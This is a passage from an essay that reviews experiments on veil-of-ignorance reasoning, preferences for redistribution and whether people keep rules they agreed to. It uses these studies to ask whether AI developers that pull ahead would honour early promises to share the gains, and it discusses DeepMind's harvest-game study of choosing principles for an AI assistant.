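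New participants split in the same way when the experimenter dropped the questions and assigned earnings purely by chance, so the high earners' choices probably did not depend on feeling that they deserved their earnings. Most of those who did not vote in their own interest had earnings close to the average and little to lose. Conversation made more difference. When students who knew their earnings could chat anonymously for five minutes before making their proposals, the share proposing no redistribution fell from almost 35 percent to about 15 percent, and many more proposed pooling half. Nearly all of that change came from high earners. Nobody saved the messages, so we cannot tell whether the students responded to arguments, to pleading or to the mere presence of the others.

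Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, followed the same people from one state of knowledge to another. They told 336 students at Brown University that incomes in the experiment would range from 11 cents to $100, in proportion to incomes in the United States. Chance, the average income of the student's home area, a quiz or the computer game Tetris would determine who received what. The students chose a tax rate, with the proceeds to be divided equally, under three conditions:

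- **Uninvolved:** the tax would apply only to other people's incomes, and the student would receive about $20, less a charge in most sessions that rose with the tax she chose.
- **Uncertain:** the tax would apply to the student's own income, which she did not yet know.
- **Informed:** the student had learned her rank and could revise her choice.

When students had no stake in the outcome, they chose an average tax of 49 percent if chance would set incomes and 37 percent if the quiz would. They apparently thought people had a better claim to money they had earned. When their own incomes were at stake but uncertain, the average tax they chose for incomes set by chance rose by about five percentage points, as one would expect if some of them wanted insurance.

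Among the informed students, those in the top half chose an average tax of 20.7 percent, and the rest chose an average of 83.1 percent. Whether income was earned or unearned had affected the same students' choices as outsiders, but it no longer made any systematic difference. Self-interest didn't explain every choice, since nearly a third of the students who would have made the most money with no tax still chose one.

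Durante and colleagues also found that students who had chosen higher taxes as outsiders tended to choose higher taxes once they knew their own rank. The effect was rather small. Adding the earlier choice to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained by only 2 percent, and a student's rank predicted her choice far better. Everyone made the outsider choice first, which may partly explain even this small link. Some students may have wanted to look consistent, while others may have felt free to be selfish after showing some generosity. Durante and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

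Takesue and colleagues saw a similar swing when they asked people to vote repeatedly on redistribution, sometimes behind a veil and sometimes knowing their income class. A quarter of any money transferred was lost. Behind the veil, people chose full equality in 27.7 percent of votes. When they knew they were in the low class, they chose it about 90 percent of the time, and when they knew they were in the high class, they voted for no redistribution about 81 percent of the time. Even so, 76 percent of participants voted against their own interest at least once when they were in the high class, though few did so reliably.

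In *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian (2023) varied both whether people had a stake and whether they knew their rank. Their 180 participants in Venice played 12 rounds in changing groups of three. In each round, one member became an outside observer with a fixed 75 points. The other two took a short test, which earned the better scorer 100 points and the worse scorer 50. Then 20 or 40 points moved from one to the other by chance. All three voted on a tax to narrow the gap, and the middle vote won.

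When the two players knew who had scored better, they voted mostly out of self-interest. Hiding the result made them less selfish, and this remained true after Bernasconi and colleagues accounted for each player's guess about her rank and her attitude to risk. The wish to insure against a low rank may therefore not fully explain the change, although the evidence on risk attitudes comes from players' self-ratings on a questionnaire. The observers, who had nothing to gain, also responded to what the players knew. When luck had put the worse scorer ahead, observers voted for an average tax of 72 percent if the players did not know their ranks and 61 percent if they did.

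A veil does not always make people want more equality. Bone, Crosetto and colleagues, in *Chance versus choice*, describe the results of earlier comparisons as mixed. In one, by Herne and Suojanen, people favoured the highest minimum no more behind the veil than when they knew their position. In another, by Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, people behind the veil cared more about efficiency and set tighter limits on taxation. The UCLA results suggest why the direction might vary. People behind a veil want more sharing than people who know they are ahead, but less than people who know they are behind. The veil's effect on the average depends on how many people are in each of these two groups and how strongly each group reacts.

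### Promises made with a winner's expectations

In most of these experiments, people behind the veil could not guess their position. When they had some basis for guessing, they voted according to their guesses. Before the quiz and the Tetris game, Durante and colleagues asked the students where they expected to rank. Those who expected to finish first or second out of 20 chose an average tax of about 3 percent, while those who expected one of the bottom three places chose about 76 percent. The students did not yet know their results, and almost half of their guesses were too optimistic.

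Similarly, founders of an AI company who were confident of success had a reason to avoid promising much, so a generous promise from them would be stronger evidence of their concern for others than the same promise from people who thought success unlikely. But this holds only if the founders expected to have to pay. The students who chose low taxes knew that the experimenters might put their choice into effect.

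### The same people in changing positions

In *People's Preferences for Inequality Respond Instantly to Changes in Status* (Vuletich, Gray and Payne, 2023), 138 participants across two experiments voted on how to distribute rewards between high and low positions in a simulated society. They first voted behind a veil of ignorance, before a game of chance assigned each of them a status. They kept voting as their status changed repeatedly over five rounds, which gave 690 observations.

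Behind the veil, people preferred an unequal distribution that favoured the top. This fits the groups that wanted a floor but no ceiling, and the UCLA students who wanted to pool about a third of their earnings. The veil restrains people from favouring themselves, but it does not guarantee that they will choose equality or anything near it.

Self-interest affected the votes as soon as people learned their status. Those at the top were satisfied with the distribution they had established behind the veil, while those at the bottom wanted more equality. When people's status changed, their views about the right amount of inequality changed too. As inequality in the society grew, people at the top and bottom disagreed more, mainly because those at the bottom demanded more equality.

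The repeated changes rule out some explanations that surveys of rich and poor people cannot. In a survey, the rich may favour inequality because of their upbringing, or because people who favour it are more likely to pursue wealth. Here, the same person preferred different distributions within a single session after only luck had changed her position, and no one at the top could reasonably claim to have earned their place. The vote behind the veil always came first, so practice or boredom could have influenced the later votes, but it is hard to see how either would make people at the top and bottom move in different directions.

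The people at the top were satisfied with the rule, but it gave them the largest share, so their satisfaction is only weak evidence that they thought it fair. If the ballot let them ask for an even larger share, their satisfaction may show some restraint, because a thoroughly selfish person would have asked for more.

In the UCLA and Brown experiments, people favoured substantial redistribution before they knew their position. This would have cost the winners money, and the winners wanted much less of it. Together, the results suggest that people who come out ahead are content with a rule chosen behind the veil when it favours them, but tend to turn against one that makes them share. A developer's promise to share the gains of AI is the second kind of rule, so the satisfied winners in Vuletich and colleagues' experiment are a poor model for a developer that has pulled ahead.

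The losers in that experiment changed their minds most visibly, but they broke no agreement. The experimenters had invited them to vote again, and no participant had promised the others to stand by the original distribution or held money that she could withhold in defiance of it. The votes show that position quickly changes what people prefer, but not how many people would keep an agreement they no longer liked.

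## Experiments that test whether people keep the rule they agreed to

Few researchers have let people agree on a rule behind a veil of ignorance and then left them free to profit by breaking it. Much of the evidence comes from the economists Sacconi and Faillo and their colleagues, who studied whether the sense of justice Rawls described could solve Gauthier's compliance problem, the question of why people would keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it. When groups stayed together after agreeing on a rule, between half and about two thirds of their members kept it.

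### The Exclusion Game

Faillo and colleagues gave groups of four players 60 tokens, each worth €0.50. Three active players separately claimed 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth player, who had no say, got whatever remained. She got 15 if all three claimed 15 and nothing if all three claimed 20, which is why the researchers call it the Exclusion Game. Each claim reduced only the fourth player's share, so an active player who cared only about money would claim 20 whatever she expected the others to do.

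Some groups played without any agreement. In others, the four members first voted on a rule without knowing which three would be active players and which one would be powerless. They could choose 15 tokens each, 18 for each active player and 6 for the powerless one, or 20 for each active player and nothing for the powerless one. They had ten attempts to reach a unanimous vote, and a group that failed would have received only the €3 show-up fee. The computer then assigned the roles at random, and each active player either applied the rule or claimed a different amount. The players were anonymous, played once and had no way to punish one another.

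All 69 groups that voted reached agreement, and 63 of them chose equal shares. These votes are weak evidence of commitment to equal shares, because they bound nobody, any unanimous vote let the group go on to play for money, and equal division is the easiest rule for strangers to settle on when they can't talk. The groups' behavior after the vote is more informative.

| Claim by active players | No agreement (42 players) | After an agreement (54 players) |
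|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | Under 5% | 46% |
| 18 tokens | About 21% | About 17% |
| 20 tokens | About 74% | 37% |

Of the 54 active players whose groups had voted and stayed together, 27 kept the rule, which for nearly all of them meant accepting €7.50 when they could have had €10. Active players' claims left the powerless player with about 8 tokens on average after an agreement and about 2 without one. The agreement helped her a good deal, but she still got only about half of the 15 tokens that almost every group had voted to give her. If each active player decided independently, all three would keep the rule in only one group out of eight.

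### The same people before and after an agreement

The players with and without an agreement were different people. An earlier study, *Conformity, Reciprocity and the Sense of Justice* (Sacconi and Faillo, 2008), tested the same people in both situations. It used a smaller game, in which two active players each claimed €3, €4 or €6 out of €12 and a third player got the rest. The 150 students in Trento first played every role with no agreement, and 59 percent claimed €6 both times they were active.

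The students then joined new groups of three and voted on a rule before learning their roles. Of the 50 groups, 32 chose equal thirds. Another 15 chose €6 for each active player and nothing for the third player, even though every voter had a one in three chance of being that player. Finally, the students played again, and those in active roles could follow or ignore their group's rule.

Of the 64 active players who had agreed on equal thirds, 43 kept the rule, which cost them €2 each. Of the 30 who had agreed to leave the third player with nothing, 29 kept theirs, but this is not evidence of compliance, because the rule told them to do what paid best. Comparing the two results gives only a rough idea of how a €2 cost affects whether people keep a rule, because the groups had chosen their own rules and those that chose differently may have contained different kinds of people.

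Most of the players who held back after the vote had not done so consistently before it. Of the 85 active players who had claimed €6 at least once before the vote, 32 claimed €4 after it, while only 3 of the 15 who had been modest before claimed more. Sacconi and Faillo argue that a fixed dislike of inequality can't explain this, because the same people had shown little sign of it an hour earlier. A wish to repay kindness can't explain it either, since the powerless player had no chance to be kind to anyone.

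However, everybody played the version with an agreement second, and no comparison group played twice without voting, so repetition could explain some of the difference. The students also had to vote on a general principle first, and one of the two options stated that the player who could not choose should receive no less than the others. Some may have taken this as a hint about what the experimenters hoped to see. Repetition can't explain the gap in the four-player game, where each person played once, but a similar hint might, because the players without an agreement never had to consider a rule of equal shares.

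### The conformity preferences model

Sacconi and Faillo explain the change with the conformity preferences model. In this model a person cares about money, but she also gains satisfaction from acting on a fair principle she has agreed to, provided that she expects the others to act on it as well. Her total satisfaction, V, is

V = U + λF

where U is her own payoff and λ is the weight she puts on acting justly. F runs from 0 to 1 and comes from multiplying two numbers. One measures how fully she conforms to the principle, given what she expects the others to do. The other measures how fully she expects them to conform, given what she thinks they expect of her. If either number is zero, F is zero and only money counts.

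To measure conformity, the model needs a score for how just each outcome is. It uses the product of all the players' payoffs, which for a fixed total is highest when everyone receives the same amount. In the four-player game, if every active player claims either 15 or 20, the scores are:

| Active players who claim 20 | Payoffs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 50,625 |
| One | 20, 15, 15, 10 | 45,000 |
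| Two | 20, 20, 15, 5 | 30,000 |
| Three | 20, 20, 20, 0 | 0 |

Suppose Carla is an active player who has agreed to equal shares and expects the other two to claim 15. If she also claims 15, the product is 50,625, the highest she can reach, so her own conformity is 1. If she claims 20, the product falls to 45,000, the lowest she can cause, and her conformity is 0. If she claims 18, the product is 48,600, which is 64 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest, so her conformity is 0.64. Since she expects full conformity from the others, F equals her own conformity.

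Her choice then depends on λ. If justice is worth 10 tokens to her, claiming 15 gives her a total of 25, claiming 18 gives 24.4 and claiming 20 gives only 20, so she keeps the agreement. If justice is worth 6 tokens, she compromises and claims 18, which gives her the highest total, 21.84. If it is worth 2, she claims 20.

Now suppose instead that Carla expects the other two to claim 20 and thinks they expect the same of her. She expects no conformity from them, so F is zero whatever she does, and she claims 20 even if justice is worth 10 tokens to her. This conditional compliance has an odd consequence. Her restraint would raise the product from 0 to 30,000, far more than the rise from 45,000 to 50,625 for which she was willing to give up tokens when the others behaved well. The powerless player would gain five tokens in either case, and she needs them more when she would otherwise get nothing.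 Someone who cared about the powerless player for that player's own sake would hold back in both cases. In the model, Carla cares about doing her part in a shared arrangement, which no longer exists if the others have abandoned it.

Two outcomes are therefore stable among people who care enough about justice. Either everyone keeps the rule or everyone takes the maximum, in each case because they expect the others to do the same. In the model, an agreement gives people a principle to conform to, without which λ has no effect, and leads them to expect conformity from one another.

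In *Conformity Preferences and the Rawlsian Sense of Justice*, a 2025 restatement, Cecchini Manara, Faillo and Sacconi give the content of the principle more importance. They argue that people conform because they have accepted the principle as fair under impartial conditions, whereas in other theories people act from guilt or simply follow an established social norm. None of the experiments can separate these motives. To show that fairness itself affects compliance, the researchers would need to find that people who agreed to a costly unfair rule broke it more often than others broke a fair rule that cost the same to keep. But in the Exclusion Game the less fair rules also cost the active players less, and hardly any of the four-player groups chose them. People who kept the equal rule may have cared about justice or simply disliked going back on a vote.

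The 2025 version also assumes that everyone in a society puts the same weight on justice. This fits poorly with the results of the three-player game, where 42 people who expected their partner to keep the equal rule kept it themselves, while five who apparently expected the same broke it. The earlier version let the weight differ from person to person, which seems more realistic.

### Whether expectations come before choices

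Expectations and choices were closely linked. In the three-player game, 42 of the 43 people who kept the equal rule expected their partner to keep it, and 16 of the 21 who broke it expected their partner to break it. In the four-player game, after adjusting for age, sex and experience of earlier experiments, Faillo and colleagues found that players who had made an agreement were 49 percentage points less likely to claim 20 than players who had not, and 65 points less likely to expect the others to claim 20. When Faillo and colleagues also adjusted for these expectations, the agreement had no significant further effect. They conclude that the agreement works by changing what people expect of one another.

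Self-interest can't explain this link between what players expect of others and what they do themselves. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, an active player in the Exclusion Game loses nothing when another active player breaks the agreement, so she isn't protecting herself if she breaks it because she expects others to. She may feel that the agreement no longer holds, or she may not want to be the only one who gives something up for it.

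Faillo and colleagues also asked each player which claim she thought the others considered right. When this differed from the claim she expected them to make, her own claim tended to match the one she expected and was not significantly linked to the one she thought they considered right. Across all the versions with a vote, 52 active players made the claim they expected of others while thinking that the others considered a different claim right. Of these, 45 had broken their group's rule. Public agreement about what is right seems to have little effect on people who doubt that anyone will act on it.

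But in both experiments, the experimenters asked about expectations only after the players had made their claims, which weakens the case that expectations cause compliance. A player who has just taken the maximum has a motive to believe that everyone else did too, because it makes her own conduct look ordinary. Even if she has no wish to excuse herself, she might judge what other people do by her own decision.

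Sacconi and Faillo's account of how an agreement creates expectations makes this worry harder to dismiss. They suggest that a person who agrees to a plan pictures somebody carrying it out and, without evidence to the contrary, uses that picture to predict what the others will do. This is a plausible reason why a non-binding vote could still build trust. But if people predict others by looking at themselves, a player who privately intends to break the rule will expect the others to break it too, and her expectation will result from her decision.

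Faillo and colleagues tested statistically whether players' choices influenced their expectations and found no sign that they did. For the comparison between players with and without an agreement, the test assumed that previous experience of experiments affects what people expect but has no direct effect on what they claim. That is doubtful, since experienced participants may have learned to take the money regardless of what they expect. A more convincing test would change people's expectations before they choose, for instance by telling some that most earlier players had kept the rule and others that most had broken it.

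If the researchers are right about the direction, a company would be most likely to break its early promise when it starts to believe its rivals are breaking theirs, even if their conduct does it no harm.

### Newcomers to a group

People might keep a rule because they think it is fair, or because they agreed on it with the people they are now playing with. To separate these reasons, Faillo and colleagues ran two more versions of the four-player game, in which one active player from each group moved to a different group after the vote. The newcomer learned which rule the new group had chosen. The hosts, meaning the two active players who stayed, knew which rule the newcomer's old group had chosen in only one of the two versions. Because nearly every group had voted for equal shares, hosts and newcomers had usually agreed to the same rule in separate groups.

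| Active players who kept the rule | Hosts | Newcomers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moved | – | – | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Hosts did not know the newcomer's earlier rule | 17 of 44 (39%) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 26 of 66 (39%) |
| Hosts knew the newcomer's earlier rule | 29 of 58 (50%) | 9 of 29 (31%) | 38 of 87 (44%) |

Faillo and colleagues conclude that taking part in the same agreement matters more than having agreed to the same rule. They reason that if the rule alone mattered, compliance should have recovered once the hosts knew the newcomer had chosen it too, but it did not recover significantly. They suggest that people who vote together know what happened during the vote, and may feel some solidarity even though they never learn who the others are.

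The evidence for this is weak, because with so few players, a fall from 50 percent to 39 or 44 percent could easily be chance. The result for expectations is stronger. After adjusting for other factors, including how many votes a group had needed, Faillo and colleagues found that players in mixed groups were significantly less likely to expect the others to comply. But the earlier problem applies here too, since players reported their expectations after choosing. When the hosts knew the newcomer's earlier rule, they kept their own rule as often as players in groups where nobody had moved, so the whole shortfall in that version came from the newcomers. That would be unexpected if knowing the rule made no difference.

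A company's staff, directors and investors change over the years, so many of the people who decide whether to keep a founder's promise had no part in making it. The experiment doesn't quite cover their situation, because every newcomer had recently voted for a rule in some group, almost always the same rule. A manager who arrives years later has made no such agreement, and she would probably feel no more bound than these newcomers did.

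### Unequal working time

In the Exclusion Game the money comes from the experimenter, but people may feel more entitled to money they have worked for, as the winners of a commercial race usually have. In an experiment at the University of Granada, published in the *Journal of Institutional Economics* in 2022, 236 students worked in pairs and earned €0.15 for each word they turned into a number code. The computer randomly gave one partner ten minutes to work and the other six. Each partner then proposed how to divide their joint earnings, and the computer chose one of the two proposals at random to carry out.

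The students could choose one of five rules or name any percentage. The researchers were most interested in the rule that corrects for the unequal start. Under this rule, each partner keeps what she produced in her first six minutes, and the two split what the luckier partner produced in her extra four. If both partners code five words a minute, the luckier one produces 50 words and the other 30.

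| Rule | Ten-minute partner | Six-minute partner |
|---|---|---|
| Split everything equally | 40 | 40 |
| Each keeps what she produced | 50 | 30 |
| Redress the extra time | 40 | 40 |
| Divide by words per minute | 40 | 40 |
| The partner whose proposal counts takes all | 80 or 0 | 0 or 80 |

Some pairs went straight to work. Others first had to agree on one of the rules, without knowing who would have more time. Half of these pairs made proposals and counter-proposals on screen, and the rest discussed the choice in an anonymous chat for up to five minutes. As in the Exclusion Game, the agreement was not binding, but a pair that failed to reach one would have earned only the fee for turning up. In both versions, about 58 percent of students agreed on redress.

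Overall, 60 percent of students kept the rule they had agreed on. Of those who had agreed on redress, 54 percent kept it after bargaining and 68 percent after a chat. Across all five rules, students also complied more often after a chat. The researchers linked the whole difference to expectations, because students who had chatted were more likely to think their partner would comply. Again, the students stated these expectations only after choosing.

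These rates may understate how far people honoured the substance of their agreement. About a quarter of the students who abandoned redress switched to an equal split, which pays the same when both partners work equally fast. Another 37 percent let each partner keep what she had produced, which favours the person who had more time. Even among students who had made no agreement, only about 14 percent proposed to take everything. Agreeing on redress raised the share who applied it from 16 to about 40 percent, but many of the others would have followed some defensible rule anyway. The four-player Exclusion Game was a harder test in this respect, since three quarters of its players took the maximum when they had no agreement.

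The ten-minute partners matter most for predicting what winners will do. Cecchini Manara and colleagues write that even people in positions of advantage kept to the fairness principles they had agreed on. In a doctoral thesis, *Liberal-egalitarianism as a fair joint commitment*, Marcon later replicated the bargaining version in Trento and added two others in which students chose a rule on their own. Across the three versions, however, ten-minute partners were significantly less likely than six-minute partners to choose redress beforehand and then stick to it. Nobody knew their working time when they first chose, so the difference must have come from what people did after they learned it. Marcon found no significant evidence that making an agreement narrowed this gap.

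Having ten minutes was only a mild advantage. It let a student produce more but gave her no more power over the division, because each partner's proposal had an equal chance of taking effect. Either could have proposed to take everything, so even the unlucky partner gave something up by following the agreed rule. Neither was in the position of a party too strong for anyone to overrule.

Marcon's added versions help to show what an agreement adds beyond having picked a rule. After a real agreement, 38 of 56 students kept the rule. When students chose a rule alone and could later confirm or change it, 27 of 60 confirmed it. When they also learned which rule their partner had picked, 32 of 58 did. (The thesis prints the last two results under each other's headings, but its group sizes and statistical tests show which is which.) *Distributive Justice in the Lab* (Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo,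 2020), the journal version of this work, concludes that actual agreements give people a motive to follow fair rules.

The gap between 68 and 45 percent is unlikely to be chance, so people do seem more likely to keep a choice they agreed on with somebody. It is less clear that agreement makes redress much easier to keep. Among students who had chosen redress, 25 of 36 kept it after an agreement and 11 of 22 after choosing alone, a difference that could be chance in groups this small. Since half of those who chose alone still complied, Marcon goes too far in calling a prior agreement a necessary condition for compliance with redress. The replication also casts some doubt on the special value of a chat, because 69 percent of students in Trento kept redress after bargaining on screen, about the same as in Granada after a conversation.

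### Is half a high rate?

The researchers think these rates are high. Faillo and colleagues write that with a well-designed agreement "the ex-post problem of compliance can easily be solved". The Granada researchers describe 60 percent as high and conclude that it is realistic to design firms around principles of justice. They reason that standard economic theory predicts no costly compliance in these one-off games. They also point out that students could name any percentage they liked, so nobody was forced to comply.

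The results are strong evidence against that theory, which predicts that an agreement nobody enforces will have no effect on selfish people. Here, such an agreement multiplied the share of equal claims roughly tenfold. But people kept it only half the time, which is not much for anyone to rely on. The powerless player in the four-player game could not have counted on her 15 tokens. The procedure left her with about 8, so "easily solved" is a poor description of it.

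Some features of the experiments probably raised compliance. Keeping the rule cost only €2 or €2.50 in the two Exclusion Games, though that was a quarter to a third of what an active player could have earned. Players made their choice soon after voting, so they had little time to forget the agreement or find reasons why it no longer applied. They also got a clear reminder of the rule when they made their choice, which people drifting away from an old promise rarely get. In the three-player game each active player had to decide explicitly whether to implement the rule, and in Granada the screen highlighted it among the options.

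Other features of the experiments probably made participants less likely to keep the agreement. Anonymous players who meet once have no reputation to protect and no court or regulator to fear, whereas a company that breaks a public promise may have to worry about all three. The participants were also students. In the three-player game, many came from economics courses, and Marcon cites research that found economics students less concerned with equality than others. A broader sample might have kept the agreement more often.

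We can't easily tell which of these influences is stronger, and none of the experiments varied the cost of keeping the rule while holding everything else the same. In the conformity preferences model, as with guilt in the prisoner's dilemma, a high enough cost outweighs the motive to comply. About half of the people in the experiments gave up at least a few euros to keep the rule. We can't estimate from this how many would still comply if it cost them a month's pay or a controlling share in a company.

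## Whether reasoning behind the veil changes later choices

The players in the Exclusion Game had agreed on a rule with other people. A person can also reason about a rule alone behind a veil of ignorance, without promising anything to anyone, and then learn her own position. If the reasoning itself changes her, she may keep favouring a fair rule after it stops benefiting her, even if nobody holds her to it. Several experiments test this by having people reason behind a veil and then judge or choose with full knowledge. Most record only opinions, or choices that require no sacrifice from the chooser.

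### A principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested Gabriel's proposal that people could choose principles for AI behind a veil. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain through an online platform for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some with many trees and others with few. Participants expected a bonus for every tree. In four of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other three members were people, although they were computer programs.

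The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. Under the prioritarian principle, "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged", the assistant helped in the sparse fields. Under the maximization principle, "Collect as many trees as possible", it helped in the dense fields, where it could gather more. A control group knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest found out afterwards. Participants were told that nobody else in the group would find out who had chosen, so they could not gain approval by choosing generously.

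| Study | What was different | Participants analysed | Odds ratio for the prioritarian choice, veil against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants harvested trees in a real-time game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
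| 5 | Bar charts only, with no description of the principles | 196 | No significant effect |

If 40 in every 100 controls had made the prioritarian choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63 in 100 people behind the veil made it, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean that about 86 did. The ratio of 9.3 comes from a small study and has a very wide interval. Studies 2 and 3 were much larger and were preregistered, so an odds ratio between two and three is a better guess at the size of the effect.

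In study 5 the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left participants to work out the difference from the charts. A study of 196 people could easily miss a real effect. Still, the words "most disadvantaged" already suggest a moral reason for choosing a principle, and Weidinger and colleagues suspect that people reason less about morality without such words. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for DeepMind, the company where the researchers worked, Gabriel and McKee (2023) write that the pattern appeared "consistently across all five different variations of the game", which is a stronger claim than the result of study 5 supports.

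### Fairness or caution

A participant behind the veil might direct the assistant to the sparse fields because she cares about whoever works there, or because she fears ending up there herself. Weidinger and colleagues think concern for fairness mattered more than this fear. After the harvest they asked participants to explain their choice, and raters who didn't know each participant's group marked answers that mentioned fairness, equality or equity. People behind the veil mentioned these significantly more often in every study except study 4. In study 1, such mentions accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, on one statistical measure, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent and political orientation for 2.5 percent or less.

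This comparison favored fairness over risk attitudes as an explanation. Participants explained their choice after making it, and someone who has just sent help to the poorest fields will naturally call that fair, whatever her motive. Risk attitudes were measured in a separate questionnaire, which was less likely to match this particular decision. One participant cited not knowing which field was coming: "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That could be concern for others or a sensible way to avoid a bad result.

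Study 4 adds to the doubt because participants behind the veil favoured the prioritarian principle more than the controls did, even though they knew that the other group members were programs that could not benefit from anything. Some may have been fair out of habit, and others may have been protecting themselves. Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment separated fairness from self-protection more cleanly, and self-protection seemed to explain much of the veil's effect there.

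### Standing by the principle in a better field

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether participants endorsed their principles. After the harvest, they showed each participant a new, randomly picked field and asked which principle she would choose for another round there. The informative cases are participants whose principle had helped them in the first round but would not help them in the second. For example, a participant who had chosen the prioritarian principle and worked a sparse field would now move to a dense one, going from behind to ahead as a successful company does.

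| Study 2: share who would choose the same principle again | Behind the veil | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian principle, after moving to a dense field | 66% | 30% |
| Maximization principle, after moving to a sparse field | 29% | 33% |

People who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil were much more likely to keep it than people who had chosen it knowing that it would help them. Those who had chosen the maximization principle behind the veil dropped it about as readily as the controls did. When the researchers combined both kinds of change, the odds ratios for people repeating a choice that now went against their interest were 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3 in the first three studies. Studies 4 and 5 showed no significant difference.

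These results come from few people. Only 27 veil participants in study 1 and 96 in study 2 faced a conflict between their earlier choice and their new interest. In study 3, the researchers excluded 421 of the 707 participants from this analysis because their harvests had not matched the rank of their fields, which gave them another reason to reconsider.

Part of the gap between 66 and 30 percent could arise even if the veil changed nobody's mind. Suppose 100 participants are in sparse fields, of whom 20 always want to help the worst off and 80 want the largest harvest for themselves. If they know their fields, all 100 choose the prioritarian principle, but only the 20 would choose it again if moved to a dense field, a rate of 20 percent. Behind the veil, most of the 80 would probably pick the maximization principle, because it brings a larger harvest on average. If 20 of the 80 still choose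 the prioritarian principle out of caution, 40 people have chosen it and the same 20 would choose it again, a rate of 50 percent. The rate is higher only because self-interested participants make up a smaller share of those who chose the principle.

This sorting probably doesn't explain everything, because most people behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle. If 60 in 100 chose it in study 2, and 66 percent of them would stand by it, then about 40 in 100 both chose it and would keep it to their own disadvantage. Among controls in sparse fields, at most 30 in 100 could have done both, even if all of them had chosen the principle at first. So choosing the principle impartially does seem to have made some people take it more seriously, but the effect is smaller than the difference between 66 and 30 percent.

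### An assistant that nobody owned

The second round never took place, so participants who stood by the prioritarian principle gave up nothing. The first choice didn't affect anyone's pay either, because the researchers gave everyone the full harvesting bonus of £1.50. But they explained this only at the end, and participants had reason to think money was at stake when they first chose. To test whether participants would act on the principle, the researchers would have had to run a second round for money and let them redirect the assistant to their own fields.

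Nobody in the group had built the assistant, paid for it or taken a risk on it, either. Weidinger and colleagues list as an open question what people would choose if the AI belonged to one of the parties, and this may be the most important omission when applying the study to a company's promise. Durante and colleagues' students, as outsiders, had wanted lower taxes on earned incomes than on those that came from luck. Someone who had built the assistant might likewise think it fair to use it mainly in her own field. She could then refuse to share on grounds of fairness as well as self-interest. A veil might not remove the fairness argument, because a person who didn't know whether she would be the builder might still want builders to keep a good part of what they make.

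Participants in the harvest game could choose only between the prioritarian principle and simple maximization. They had no option like the guaranteed floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had preferred. Most participants preferred the prioritarian principle to maximization, but some of them may have wanted a floor.

Two of the researchers, Weidinger and Gabriel, told the science magazine Nautilus that the work was a "proof of concept" with relatively few online participants, and that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate processes. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, quotes the team as wanting to know whether the results would hold in other cultures and for other uses of AI. The participants were members of the public who often take part in online studies. People who would have to give something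 up if their company adopted a prioritarian principle for AI, such as founders, investors and staff, might choose differently.

### From one's own odds to a moral judgement

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether reasoning behind the veil affects later judgments of moral dilemmas. Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, they asked some people to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in a dilemma and to say what they would want for themselves. These people then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma as outsiders. A control group usually judged only the ordinary version.

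One of the dilemmas was the footbridge case, in which pushing one person into the path of a runaway trolley would save five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has five chances in six of living if the person is pushed and one in six otherwise. People who first considered these odds were more likely to approve of pushing. The same happened when taking one hospital patient off oxygen would save nine others, and when a self-driving car could spare a group of pedestrians by killing its passenger.

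This is a little surprising on Kariv and Zame's account of the veil, because the first question asked only what people would want for themselves, and a selfish person has no reason to apply that answer to a case that doesn't involve her. Participants seem to have treated their own answer as an argument about what was right. Joshua Greene told Suttie (2019), in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, that the exercise "doesn't require any warm fellow feeling for humanity". He sees this as an advantage, because getting people to work through a question is easier than getting them to care about strangers.

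Participants may also have wanted to sound consistent, having just told the experimenter that they would want the one person sacrificed. One experiment with 735 people partly addresses this. In the car dilemma, its control group imagined having a nine in ten chance of being the passenger and a one in ten chance of being a pedestrian. With one passenger and nine pedestrians, the impartial odds are the reverse. The control group did the same arithmetic and imagining as the veil group but was less likely to approve of a car that sacrifices its passenger. This is evidence against arithmetic or imagination alone producing the effect. But the reversed odds also gave selfish people a reason to protect the passenger, so the groups would have differed in the same way if people had merely stuck to their first answers. Huang and colleagues report that other controls ruled out anchoring, the influence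 of a number or answer that someone has already seen.

In the donation experiment, American participants chose between a charity that could cure two people of blindness in India for $200 and one that could cure a single person in the United States. Suttie explains that the researchers would pick one participant at random and send a real $200 to the charity that person had chosen. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), participants in the veil group first imagined having a one in three chance of being the American patient and a two in three chance of being one of the Indian patients. They were more likely than the control group to choose the Indian charity.

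So private reasoning can weaken people's preference for their own compatriots in a decision that affects someone's sight. It is harder to say how it affects their preference for themselves, because no participant could keep the $200. A company deciding whether to share its profits does have the option of keeping the money.

The veil seems to have made people less partial in both the Harvard studies and the harvest game, but it did not commit them to one theory of justice. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Weidinger and colleagues' participants gave up a larger total harvest to help the worst off. Much of this difference comes from the options people were given. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever one chooses, so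 no choice makes the worst outcome less bad, but saving five people improves everyone's odds. In the harvest game, people could improve the worst outcome by accepting a smaller total.

### When participants have a stake of their own

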